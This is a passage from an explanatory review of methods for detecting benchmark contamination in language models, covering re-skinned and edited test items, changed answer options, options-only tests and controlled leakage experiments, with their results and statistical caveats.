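When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect of re-skinning was no longer significant for four of the eight models. That leaves four of the 20 models with a drop that neither chance nor larger numbers can explain. Even these drops may not be due to memorised questions. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, the effect appeared only when the worked examples in the prompt had the standard GSM8K format. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the familiar format may have triggered learned patterns, but they accept that the models may simply be sensitive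 to format. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Adding an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues got much larger drops by adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on such questions, compared with 94.9% on ordinary re-skinned ones. Ivanova and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly for all of the 25 models.

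Ambiguous clauses may have caused much of this loss. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a retest with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were not public, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 questions. Scores fell about as far as they had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose new clause a reasonable reader might have used in the calculation, such as a note that three of a player's baskets were later counted as two points each instead of three. On the 117 questions that remained, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

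The filter may also have made the questions too easy. Two models judged which clauses were irrelevant, so they may have removed the ones that models tend to misread. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Opus kept 36%, so they often disagreed. Neither selection produced a significant drop, though. The kiwi clause seems fair, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. But if seven out of eight clauses in a test are open to objection, the total loss is a poor measure of reasoning.

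### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), a study by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changed the conventions behind a task instead of the details of a question. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where each column carries at nine, the same digits add to 100. The column-by-column procedure is the same, but a model that has mostly learned base-10 sums will tend to answer 89.

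Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did consistently and substantially worse under the altered rules, though usually better than guessing. Each task came with a simple question about the new rule to check that the models had understood it. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly and still did worse on the task, so it probably understood the rule but couldn't apply the procedure as reliably. This drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised answers, because a person who understands base 9 will also make more mistakes in it than in base 10.

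### Mystery Blocksworld

Every name in a planning task can be disguised, because the prompt contains all the rules. In Blocksworld, the solver must find a sequence of moves that stacks a set of blocks in a given arrangement. The prompt lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of such tasks, also includes versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings. In the misleading version, known as Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack". The idea comes from Drew McDermott's 1998 planning competition, which used a disguised task to check that the competing programs did not depend on one domain.

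Early language models depended almost entirely on the names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks with ordinary names, one of the tasks with misleading names and none of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the tasks with ordinary names, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that uses only the formal rules, solved all 600 disguised tasks.

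The way a model fails can be more informative than its score. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model trained specifically on planning tasks produced no valid plans when Blocksworld was disguised with new names. The model tended to ignore the new names and write actions from ordinary Blocksworld, which were not in its prompt. A solver that was only confused by the new names would still use them, but make mistakes.

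The best current models lose far less performance when a problem is re-skinned. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 from each of eight planning domains, and replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a validation program checked every plan.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Loss |
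|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

These losses can't come from memorised test items, because the tasks were new under either set of names. They show how much each model relies on familiar words when it plans. A tester who ran only the published Blocksworld tasks and their disguised versions could easily have mistaken the same losses for contamination.

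A disguise may also fail to hide the task. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure but never recognised the other four. For example, it identified the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban although every name was a random string. If its score had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost much more on the four it didn't recognise, but the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group.

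Even recent models can differ sharply in how well they solve disguised problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools on Logistics, a package-delivery domain. GPT-5.4 scored 49.3% with ordinary names and 7.3% with misleading ones, while Gemini-3-flash scored 96.8% and 97.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-5.4 scored 33.3% and Gemini-3-flash scored 97.0%. However, the grader was another language model that compared each plan with a reference plan. A planning task can have many correct solutions, so some of the GPT-5.4 plans marked wrong may have been valid.

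### Languages in a new spelling

Linguistics olympiad problems give a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate more. A model that has learned the language from its training data can skip the reasoning. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by respelling the languages. It removes the languages' names from 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems and swaps letters and letter combinations to make up to six new versions of each.

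Swapping letters at random would ruin many of the problems. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The solver has to notice that the vowels go in pairs, so a respelling may exchange one pair for another but must not split a pair. The team wrote such rules by hand for every problem. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad then checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved those problems.

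The best score among 15 model variations was about 59% on the original problems and 48%, by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. To measure the value of prior knowledge directly, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, sometimes just by translating into Welsh, but only 2% of the respelled ones.

They also ran the test on 2025 olympiad problems before those problems were published, and scores still dropped after respelling. A model can't have memorised unpublished problems, so training on the test items was not the only cause of the drop. Even on a new problem, a model still benefits from already knowing the language. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues) tested 15 models on unseen problems from the 2026 international olympiad without respelling them, so its scores may also partly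 reflect prior knowledge of the languages.

### Generating problems without an original

A tester can also replace the published questions with a program that generates problems of a given type. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) does this for 44 kinds of algorithmic task, from simple statistics to hard constraint puzzles. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, and a program computes or checks the answers. Even if a developer trained a model on a billion different instances of one task, a random test instance would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being among them.

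Among the 101 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% on the hardest group of tasks, Qwen2.5-72B 33.37% and Llama-3.3-70B 27.16%. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% without tools. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from having to do long calculations without mistakes, which a model can fail to do even if it knows the method.

Random generation prevents a model from recalling an answer, but a developer could still train a model on the task, because the generator is a public software package that can produce unlimited problems. That model would have an advantage over one that had not seen the task before. The scores also don't measure inflation on other benchmarks, since there is no published original to compare them with.

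### When the new version is harder

Familiar notation helps people as well as models. Most adults can multiply 47 by 19 on paper, but would struggle with XLVII times XIX unless they first converted the numerals. A model's score can therefore drop on a re-skinned problem even if the model wasn't relying on recall, just as it can on a confusing paraphrase. This can happen even when a planning program solves both versions equally well, because the program never uses the meaning of the words.

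Some re-skinned problems take more work to solve than the originals. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average drops of 40.54% to 49.37% on questions rewritten in logically equivalent forms. In one example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 become Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The solver has to turn the planets back into numbers, and their order from the sun is misleading because it matches the numbers for Venus (second) and Mars (fourth) but not for Jupiter (fifth) and Saturn (sixth).

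Some meaningless labels are harder for a model than others. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) found that ChatGPT reasoned worse about relations between people when the relations had random strings such as "ckxovsaq" as names than when they had plain labels such as "r1". A random string breaks into several meaningless tokens that the model has to keep together and copy exactly.

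Such copying errors may explain part of the drop in disguised planning tasks. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 of the tasks with ordinary names and 16 when every name was replaced. The additional failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules did not permit at that point. A malformed action can result from miswriting an unfamiliar name, even if the plan was sound.

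### Making the comparison fair

The most direct way to measure the added difficulty is to test people on both versions. Khouja and colleagues randomly gave each of 172 people either an original or a respelled problem, and respelling lowered performance by 5.7%. If that figure is in percentage points and holds for the whole benchmark, the unfamiliar spelling accounts for about half of the 11-point fall in the best model score. Both assumptions are shaky. The trial used only six problems, all relatively easy, and with so few people the true effect could be several points larger or smaller.

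For a second comparison, a tester can re-skin both the benchmark's items and a set of similar, unpublished problems that no model can have seen. If a model loses 12 points on the published items and 8 on the unpublished ones, 8 of the 12 points reflect the new skin's difficulty and the loss of background knowledge, and memorisation explains at most the other 4.

Matching the difficulty in advance makes both comparisons easier. The new number ranges should include the original values and produce sums with about as many digits and carries as the originals. Giving the model a calculator removes most of the remaining arithmetic errors, and short, plain labels are safer than random strings. The tester can also check whether the model reasons for longer on the re-skinned problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the disguised planning tasks than on the ordinary ones and sometimes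 reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a lower limit would probably have produced a larger drop.

Many instances per template show whether a model solves the original toy problem but fails most of its siblings. They are a poor substitute for more templates, though, because instances of one template tend to succeed or fail together. If a model has an accuracy of p on T templates with K instances each, and differences between templates account for a share r of the variance in its results, the standard error of its average score is

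√( p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/K] / T )

With an accuracy of 80%, 100 templates, 50 instances of each and a correlation of r = 0.5 between instances of the same template, the standard error is 2.9 points. Treating the 5,000 questions as independent would give 0.6 points and make too many differences look significant. The retest of GSM-Symbolic and Długosz and colleagues both avoided this error by resampling whole templates.

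The drop from the original score is also hard to measure precisely, because each template has only one original question. In the same example, even unlimited new instances would leave a standard error of 2.8 points in the drop, and a test at the 5% level would miss a real drop of 5 points more than half the time. Doubling the number of templates would reduce the standard error to 2 points.

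## Changing a question so that the answer should change

A tester can make a small change to a question that changes its answer, rather than changing how the question looks and keeping the answer. For example, if a published question asks which line in a chart is the second highest, the tester can change "highest" to "lowest". A model that recalls the published answer will still give it.

Changing the correct answer makes a model's errors more informative than in a paraphrase test, where a model can fail for many reasons. But the share of errors that match the old answer still needs a baseline. In a four-option test, a model that picks at random among the wrong options will give the old answer in a third of its errors. A model that overlooks the edit will also give the old answer, even if it has never seen the question before.

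The method goes back to contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020. A contrast set is a group of nearly identical test items, most of which have different correct answers. For example, changing a few words might turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets to catch models that relied on surface cues, but the same edits can catch a model that recalls answers.

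### Edits that break the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edits 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as little of the text as possible. Both versions have new answers, but the original method solves only the simple one. The models tested had no tools, and the newest date from early 2025.

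| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple edits test whether a model recalls answers. They didn't lower o1-mini's score, but MetaMath-13B, a small model trained for mathematics, lost almost two thirds of its score. Huang and colleagues drew problems from both parts of MATH, the training part, which developers are free to use, and the test part. With the edits, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on the test problems. That pattern is hard to explain except by recall of the training problems.

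The hard edits lowered the score of all 18 models, mostly by 10 to 25 points. This drop is weaker evidence of recall, because the edited problems are harder and would lower anyone's score. The annotators often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues therefore also looked at the kinds of mistakes the models made.

In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the solver must find the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the first presenter must have sat next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore have sat in the middle, which is true of a third of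 the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in ten of 20 attempts. In three of those, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to habits such as applying the original question's method without checking that it still fits. These shares are very rough because the sample is so small. Eight errors out of 20 are compatible with a true share from 19% to 64%.

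Plain recitation was rarer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on the hard versions matched the old answer. Gemma-2-9b gave the same response to both versions of a problem once, and no other model did so. The models mostly carried over a way of solving the original problem. In another example, the original asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation and the edited version asked for the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini found the right integers but listed them all.

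Another experiment put the original problem and its solution in the prompt to ensure that every model had seen them. This helped nearly all models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it let the large models solve many problems they had previously failed, but it also led them to fail many they had previously solved. The net gain was under 5 points for most models.

### The CharXiv remix

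In April 2026, Anthropic used answer-changing edits to check a benchmark that it knew was contaminated. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 86.1% without tools on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from research papers. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had scored 61.5%, so it mattered whether recall explained the gain.

Anthropic had removed training samples whose images matched those in its evaluations. It then searched the pretraining data for CharXiv chart questions with distinctive answers and found that most of the question-answer pairs were still there as text.

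To estimate the effect, staff edited the question or image in 100 items by hand, aiming to change the answer while keeping the difficulty about the same. Some edited questions called for a different chart label, and others for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the edited items than on the originals. *Section 6*, a set of online notes on the system card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the edited items.

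This makes large-scale recitation unlikely. If the model's clean accuracy were 85.1% and it had memorised the answers to a random half of the items, the formula for inflation would put its score on the originals at about 93%, roughly 9 points above its actual score. So a model can be exposed to most of a benchmark's answers without reciting them, perhaps because the answers appeared without the charts they describe.

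Recall could still have inflated the original scores by a smaller amount without being noticed. With 100 items in each version, the standard error of the difference is up to about 5 points. The edited items may also have been easier. If they were 5 points easier and recall had added 3 points to the original score, the model would still have scored 2 points higher after the edits. Slightly easier questions would explain why all three models did better. Anthropic reports no trial with people that would settle whether the edited items were easier.

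The remix also can't detect every benefit of exposure. If a model learned from a paper's text what a chart shows, that could help it answer a question about the second-lowest series as much as one about the second-highest. The other two models' scores don't settle this, because those models may have seen CharXiv too. A count of how often each model gave the old answer to an edited question would have been more direct evidence, but Anthropic reports only the scores.

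The system card omits MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, because Anthropic could not apply the same check to it. A large fraction of its images were in the training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and document collections. Few of its questions could easily be turned into variants of equal difficulty. A question about a chart can be changed to ask about another line, but an exam question about a particular medical scan has no obvious counterpart. Anthropic could have edited the few charts and figures in MMMU-Pro, but decided that they would be a biased sample of the benchmark. Programming benchmarks are also difficult to edit this way, so for those it compared the model's code with the gold patches.

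The omission was a change of practice, since Anthropic had reported an MMMU-Pro score in its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Others kept using the benchmark. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard with 90.64%. Vals AI later retired the test because scores had become too high to separate the models. Nobody has shown how much of those scores comes from exposure.

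### Replacing the right option

In a multiple-choice test, a tester can change the correct answer without rewording the question. If the options for the capital of Australia are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra, the tester replaces Canberra with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice. A program can do this for thousands of questions in any subject.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models this way and found that accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% of its original value. The preprint, *None of the Others* (2025), gives the detailed figures. On the English version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 66% to 9%. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell the least, from 72% to 60%. It and o3-mini were the only models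 trained specifically for reasoning.

The preprint also gives scores as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing. With M options, it is

(accuracy − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% on four-option questions corresponds to −0.21. Memorisation can't explain a result that far below chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that it had learned from other tests that this option is seldom right.

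Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the test on questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. They sampled 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct after the change. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Three other models lost 26, 34 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. Bedi and colleagues argue that the change should not affect a model that reasons through the medicine, since the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions.

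That argument leaves out a difference between the two tasks. A model can choose Canberra just by recognising it as the best option, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to rule out every other option. Many exam questions ask for the best answer, and when that answer is removed, the second best may look acceptable.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite an MMLU question that asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. When the gold answer, "a fetus", is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They screened MMLU for questions suited to this change. On average, only 73% of questions in science and mathematics subjects qualified, and about half in the social sciences. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of MMLU, so the new gold answer in their test is probably debatable for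 many questions.

### Controls for the harder format

Students find the format harder too. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the average exam score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the correct answer. That is a loss of about a third, and memorisation of the exam is not a plausible explanation for it. When Tam and colleagues tested 28 models, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, a slightly smaller relative loss. The students took a different exam, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a loss of this size can occur without contamination.

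As a control, Tam and colleagues also replaced a wrong option with "None of the above". Scores hardly changed, so the phrase itself does not confuse the models. Scores drop only when the correct option is missing, but that drop could come from either reliance on recall or the difficulty of rejecting every option.

The differences between subjects are more helpful. Accuracy fell by roughly 15% to 20% in mathematics, but by about half or more in business ethics. Both subjects come from the same public benchmark, so a model has had a similar chance to memorise their answers. But in mathematics a solver can calculate the answer and see that it isn't listed, while in ethics it has to judge each option.

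Training also removes some of the loss. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions in this format, and its accuracy when "None of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, so the training had changed its handling of the format more than its knowledge. The model also began to choose "None of the above" too readily, and its accuracy when that option was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Showing examples may not be enough. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), prompts contained solved questions whose answer was "None of the above", yet no model except two versions of GPT-4o exceeded 48.5%.

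For comparison, Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the same change to 950 questions that the models can't have seen, from a private set of Spanish university-entrance exams, in Spanish and in English translation. Across the 16 models, the English scores fell by an average of about 36 points on MMLU and 32 on the private exams. Memorisation of MMLU therefore accounts for about 4 of the 36 points, and possibly none, since the two sets of questions differ in subjects and difficulty.

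Sánchez Salido and colleagues also compared languages, expecting models to lose more in a test's original language, where they are more likely to have seen it. Average losses were slightly larger in translation for both exams, although the preprint presents the results as signs of contamination. In their summary of the 2026 version, they call the differences between languages minimal and the contamination effects partial.

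The test can also miss memorisation. A model that has memorised "Canberra" can notice that it is not among the options and choose "None of the other answers". A model that has memorised the letter D will still be right if the new option is also D. The format is a useful measure of how well a model can reject wrong answers, but a poor detector of contamination.

### Showing only the options

Another test shows the model only the answer options, without the question. Random guessing scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten. If some letters are correct more often than others, the right baseline is the score from always choosing the most common correct letter.

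A model may score above the baseline because of surface cues in the options or memorisation, but it may also have worked out what the question was.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) reports the results of this test for four open models on three benchmarks. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer.

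To check for memorisation, researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with the options left blank, or with the correct answer printed as all four, and asked for the letter. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do better than the baseline. The models barely beat it in one case and never by much, so recall of the published items probably wasn't the main reason for their success. The check would miss a model that had trained on the items with their options in another order.

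A tester can also train a model to find the cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's added wrong options, which may have made them easier to tell from the correct ones. On MMMU-Pro, the benchmark that Anthropic omitted, the model scored 51% without seeing the question or the image.

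Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. Cohen's kappa corrects for these and is 0.19 for MMLU, 0.34 for MMLU-Pro and 0.46 for MMMU-Pro. Under a simple model in which the solver either knows the answer or guesses, these values are the shares of items whose answers can be worked out from the options alone. They describe the benchmark and don't show that a model relies on cues in the options when it can also see the question.

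Without special training, current models can often choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question when the question is hidden and they see only the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), all 12 models scored well above chance this way, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, the school science test. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models exceed 50% on four-option medical questions with the question hidden.

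Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. They read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. Some models used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model tried to guess the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

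Guessing the question requires knowledge of the subject, so it is closer to solving than to exploiting a cue. However, a model that had seen the item in training would also guess it well. Balepur and colleagues found no guess that matched the original word for word, but acknowledge that they can't rule out a leak. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer, although these traces passed three standard checks for this problem.

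Editing the options can show whether a particular cue affects a model's choice. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

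A model that can exploit the answer options alone may not do so when it also sees the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a contrast set of 820 questions and found no sign that 12 models relied only on the options when they had the question too. Subtracting an options-only score from the ordinary score is therefore not a sound way to measure ability.

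Benchmark makers can remove the cues in answer options by having models write their own answers. Chandak and colleagues did this and used another model to compare each answer with the gold answer. On MATH, even a comparison model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker. However, a model that has memorised the gold answer can still write it down.

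## How much exposure raises scores, and whether rewording reveals it

Someone testing a published model usually has no copy that never saw the benchmark, so they can't measure its clean accuracy directly. Researchers can instead deliberately train one copy of a model on the test items and another without them. The difference between the two scores is the inflation from exposure. If they also test both copies on reworded items, they can check how much of that inflation a rewording test would have revealed.

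### Tasks with arbitrary answers

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) introduces 2,048 small programming tasks that nobody can solve without having seen the answer. In one kind of task, a Python function must return every record whose value reaches a threshold. The model sees the task, a unique key and four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9), but nothing in the task indicates which is right. A private list links each key to its answer. Half the tasks use the database language SQL instead of Python, and their four options are meaningless codes.

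Before testing any model, Singh ran the code with each of the four options on hidden data. A task stayed in the set only if one option gave the right output every time and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of the data.

Singh then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. For each model and programming language, Singh trained adapter A on the answers to half of the tasks and adapter B on the answers to the other half. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, and both adapters also trained on the same unrelated material. Every task therefore had one adapter that had trained on its answer and one that hadn't, so a difference between the two can't come from some tasks being easier than others.

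The two models were Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Singh tested each model with each of the two adapters and with no adapter, and gave every task in its original form, paraphrased, and re-skinned. Re-skinning renames the tables and columns in SQL, or the data fields in Python. The experiment produced 589,824 answers, 16 per task in each condition.

| Model and language | Not exposed, original wording | Exposed, original wording | Exposed, paraphrased | Exposed, re-skinned |
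|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 35.57% | 30.63% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 29.16% | 29.24% |
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 28.08% | 28.26% |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 32.72% | 27.26% |

Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised SQL scores by 3.22 points for Mistral and 10.66 points for Gemma. The other two gains fell between these, and all four were much larger than chance would explain.

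### What a rewording test would have found

A tester who had only the exposed Gemma model would have seen its SQL score fall from 35.67% to 35.57% after paraphrasing. That is a drop of 0.10 points, when the true inflation was 10.66. Comparing the two adapters on the paraphrased tasks gives an inflation of 10.31 points, so paraphrasing removed only 0.35 points of it. (The tester would have seen even less than that because the unexposed score happened to be slightly higher on the paraphrases.)

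Re-skinning lowered the same model's SQL score by 5.04 points, revealing nearly half of the inflation. For Mistral on Python, it revealed 4.59 of the 7.20 points of inflation. It revealed none in the other two cases, and paraphrasing revealed almost none in any of the four. A tester who took the paraphrased score as clean would have put Gemma's accuracy at 36% on SQL tasks, when its true accuracy was no better than guessing.

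Recall survived rewording here because all three versions of a task contain the same key, and a model that has linked the key to the answer doesn't need the rest of the text. This makes LeakScale close to a worst case for rewording tests. Real test items have no such key, although a paraphrase usually keeps their names, numbers and technical terms, which could serve the same purpose.

The size of these effects is a poor guide to how much exposure raises scores on real benchmarks. Singh repeated every answer many times at the end of training, but scaled down the adapters' influence during the test and ran Gemma on SQL at a temperature of 1.8, which makes its choices much more random. Different settings would have produced different effects. Even the largest effect is no more than a model would gain by knowing 14% of the answers and guessing the rest. The answers are also arbitrary, but a model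 can often work out the answer to a real test item, in which case exposure adds nothing. Singh trained only one adapter per condition, so the results don't show how much the effects vary between training runs.

### Reciting whole solutions

Rewording removed all of the score inflation in an experiment reported in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With only 34 million to 344 million parameters, the models were tiny by current standards and could solve almost none of the problems without having seen them in training.

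With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near that level. At around 100 copies, they jumped close to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them, but not both. Accuracy was at most 0.04% in each case, even for models trained on 316 copies.

A model with only 344 million parameters probably memorises a problem and its solution as one long string, and can't continue the string from a different beginning. Larger models are better at recognising the same question in other words, which would also explain why Abbas and colleagues raised English scores by training models on Arabic translations of the test. Current models are much closer in size to Gemma 4 31B than to the small model, so a score that doesn't drop when the questions are paraphrased is weak evidence that they haven't memorised the answers.

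The length of the answer matters as well. To score on MATH by recitation, a model has to reproduce a solution token by token without straying from it. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, the errors become rarer as the recitation goes on, because the model has more of the memorised text to go by. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token) as

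E + A × t^(−α)

where E is an error that never goes away, A is the size of the error that does, and α is how quickly it shrinks. The chance of reciting the whole solution is e to the power of minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, that chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. If E is close to zero but α is 1 or less, the sum keeps growing slowly, so long recitations eventually fail.

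Sampling at a higher temperature makes a model more likely to stray from a memorized solution. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The largest model, trained on 316 copies, lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

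An unusually large drop in score at a higher temperature could therefore be a sign of recitation. Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum", but they showed this only for models that had to recite the whole solution. A model that can write its own reasoning and remembers only the final answer has just a few tokens to get right, so a higher temperature may not expose it. The same is true of a multiple-choice test, where the memorised answer is a single letter.

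### Why a leak can have little effect

Leaked items can also fade from a model during later training. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on up to 16 times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter and is meant to make the best use of computing power. As they added new text, the loss on the MATH solutions fell for uncontaminated models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, because the new text diluted the leaked solutions.

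Fine-tuning the models on MATH's official training problems had a similar effect. It lowered the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning usually lowered the loss even for contaminated models. These models were learning something general about the problems while forgetting the memorised solutions.

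Sebastian Bordt and colleagues had already reported this kind of forgetting in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025). They leaked items from seven multiple-choice benchmarks to models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and found that the effect on scores shrank as training continued on fresh data. Developers now routinely train well past 20 tokens per parameter, which suggests that a leak early in pretraining may have little effect on the final score.

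*The Contamination Paradox* (2025) offers an explanation for why leaks have large effects in some experiments and almost none in others. How much of a test set a model memorises depends on its number of parameters (its capacity) and on how much memorising the test set would lower its training loss compared with everything else it could learn (its incentive). The incentive depends on the leaked items' share of the training data, not on the number of copies.

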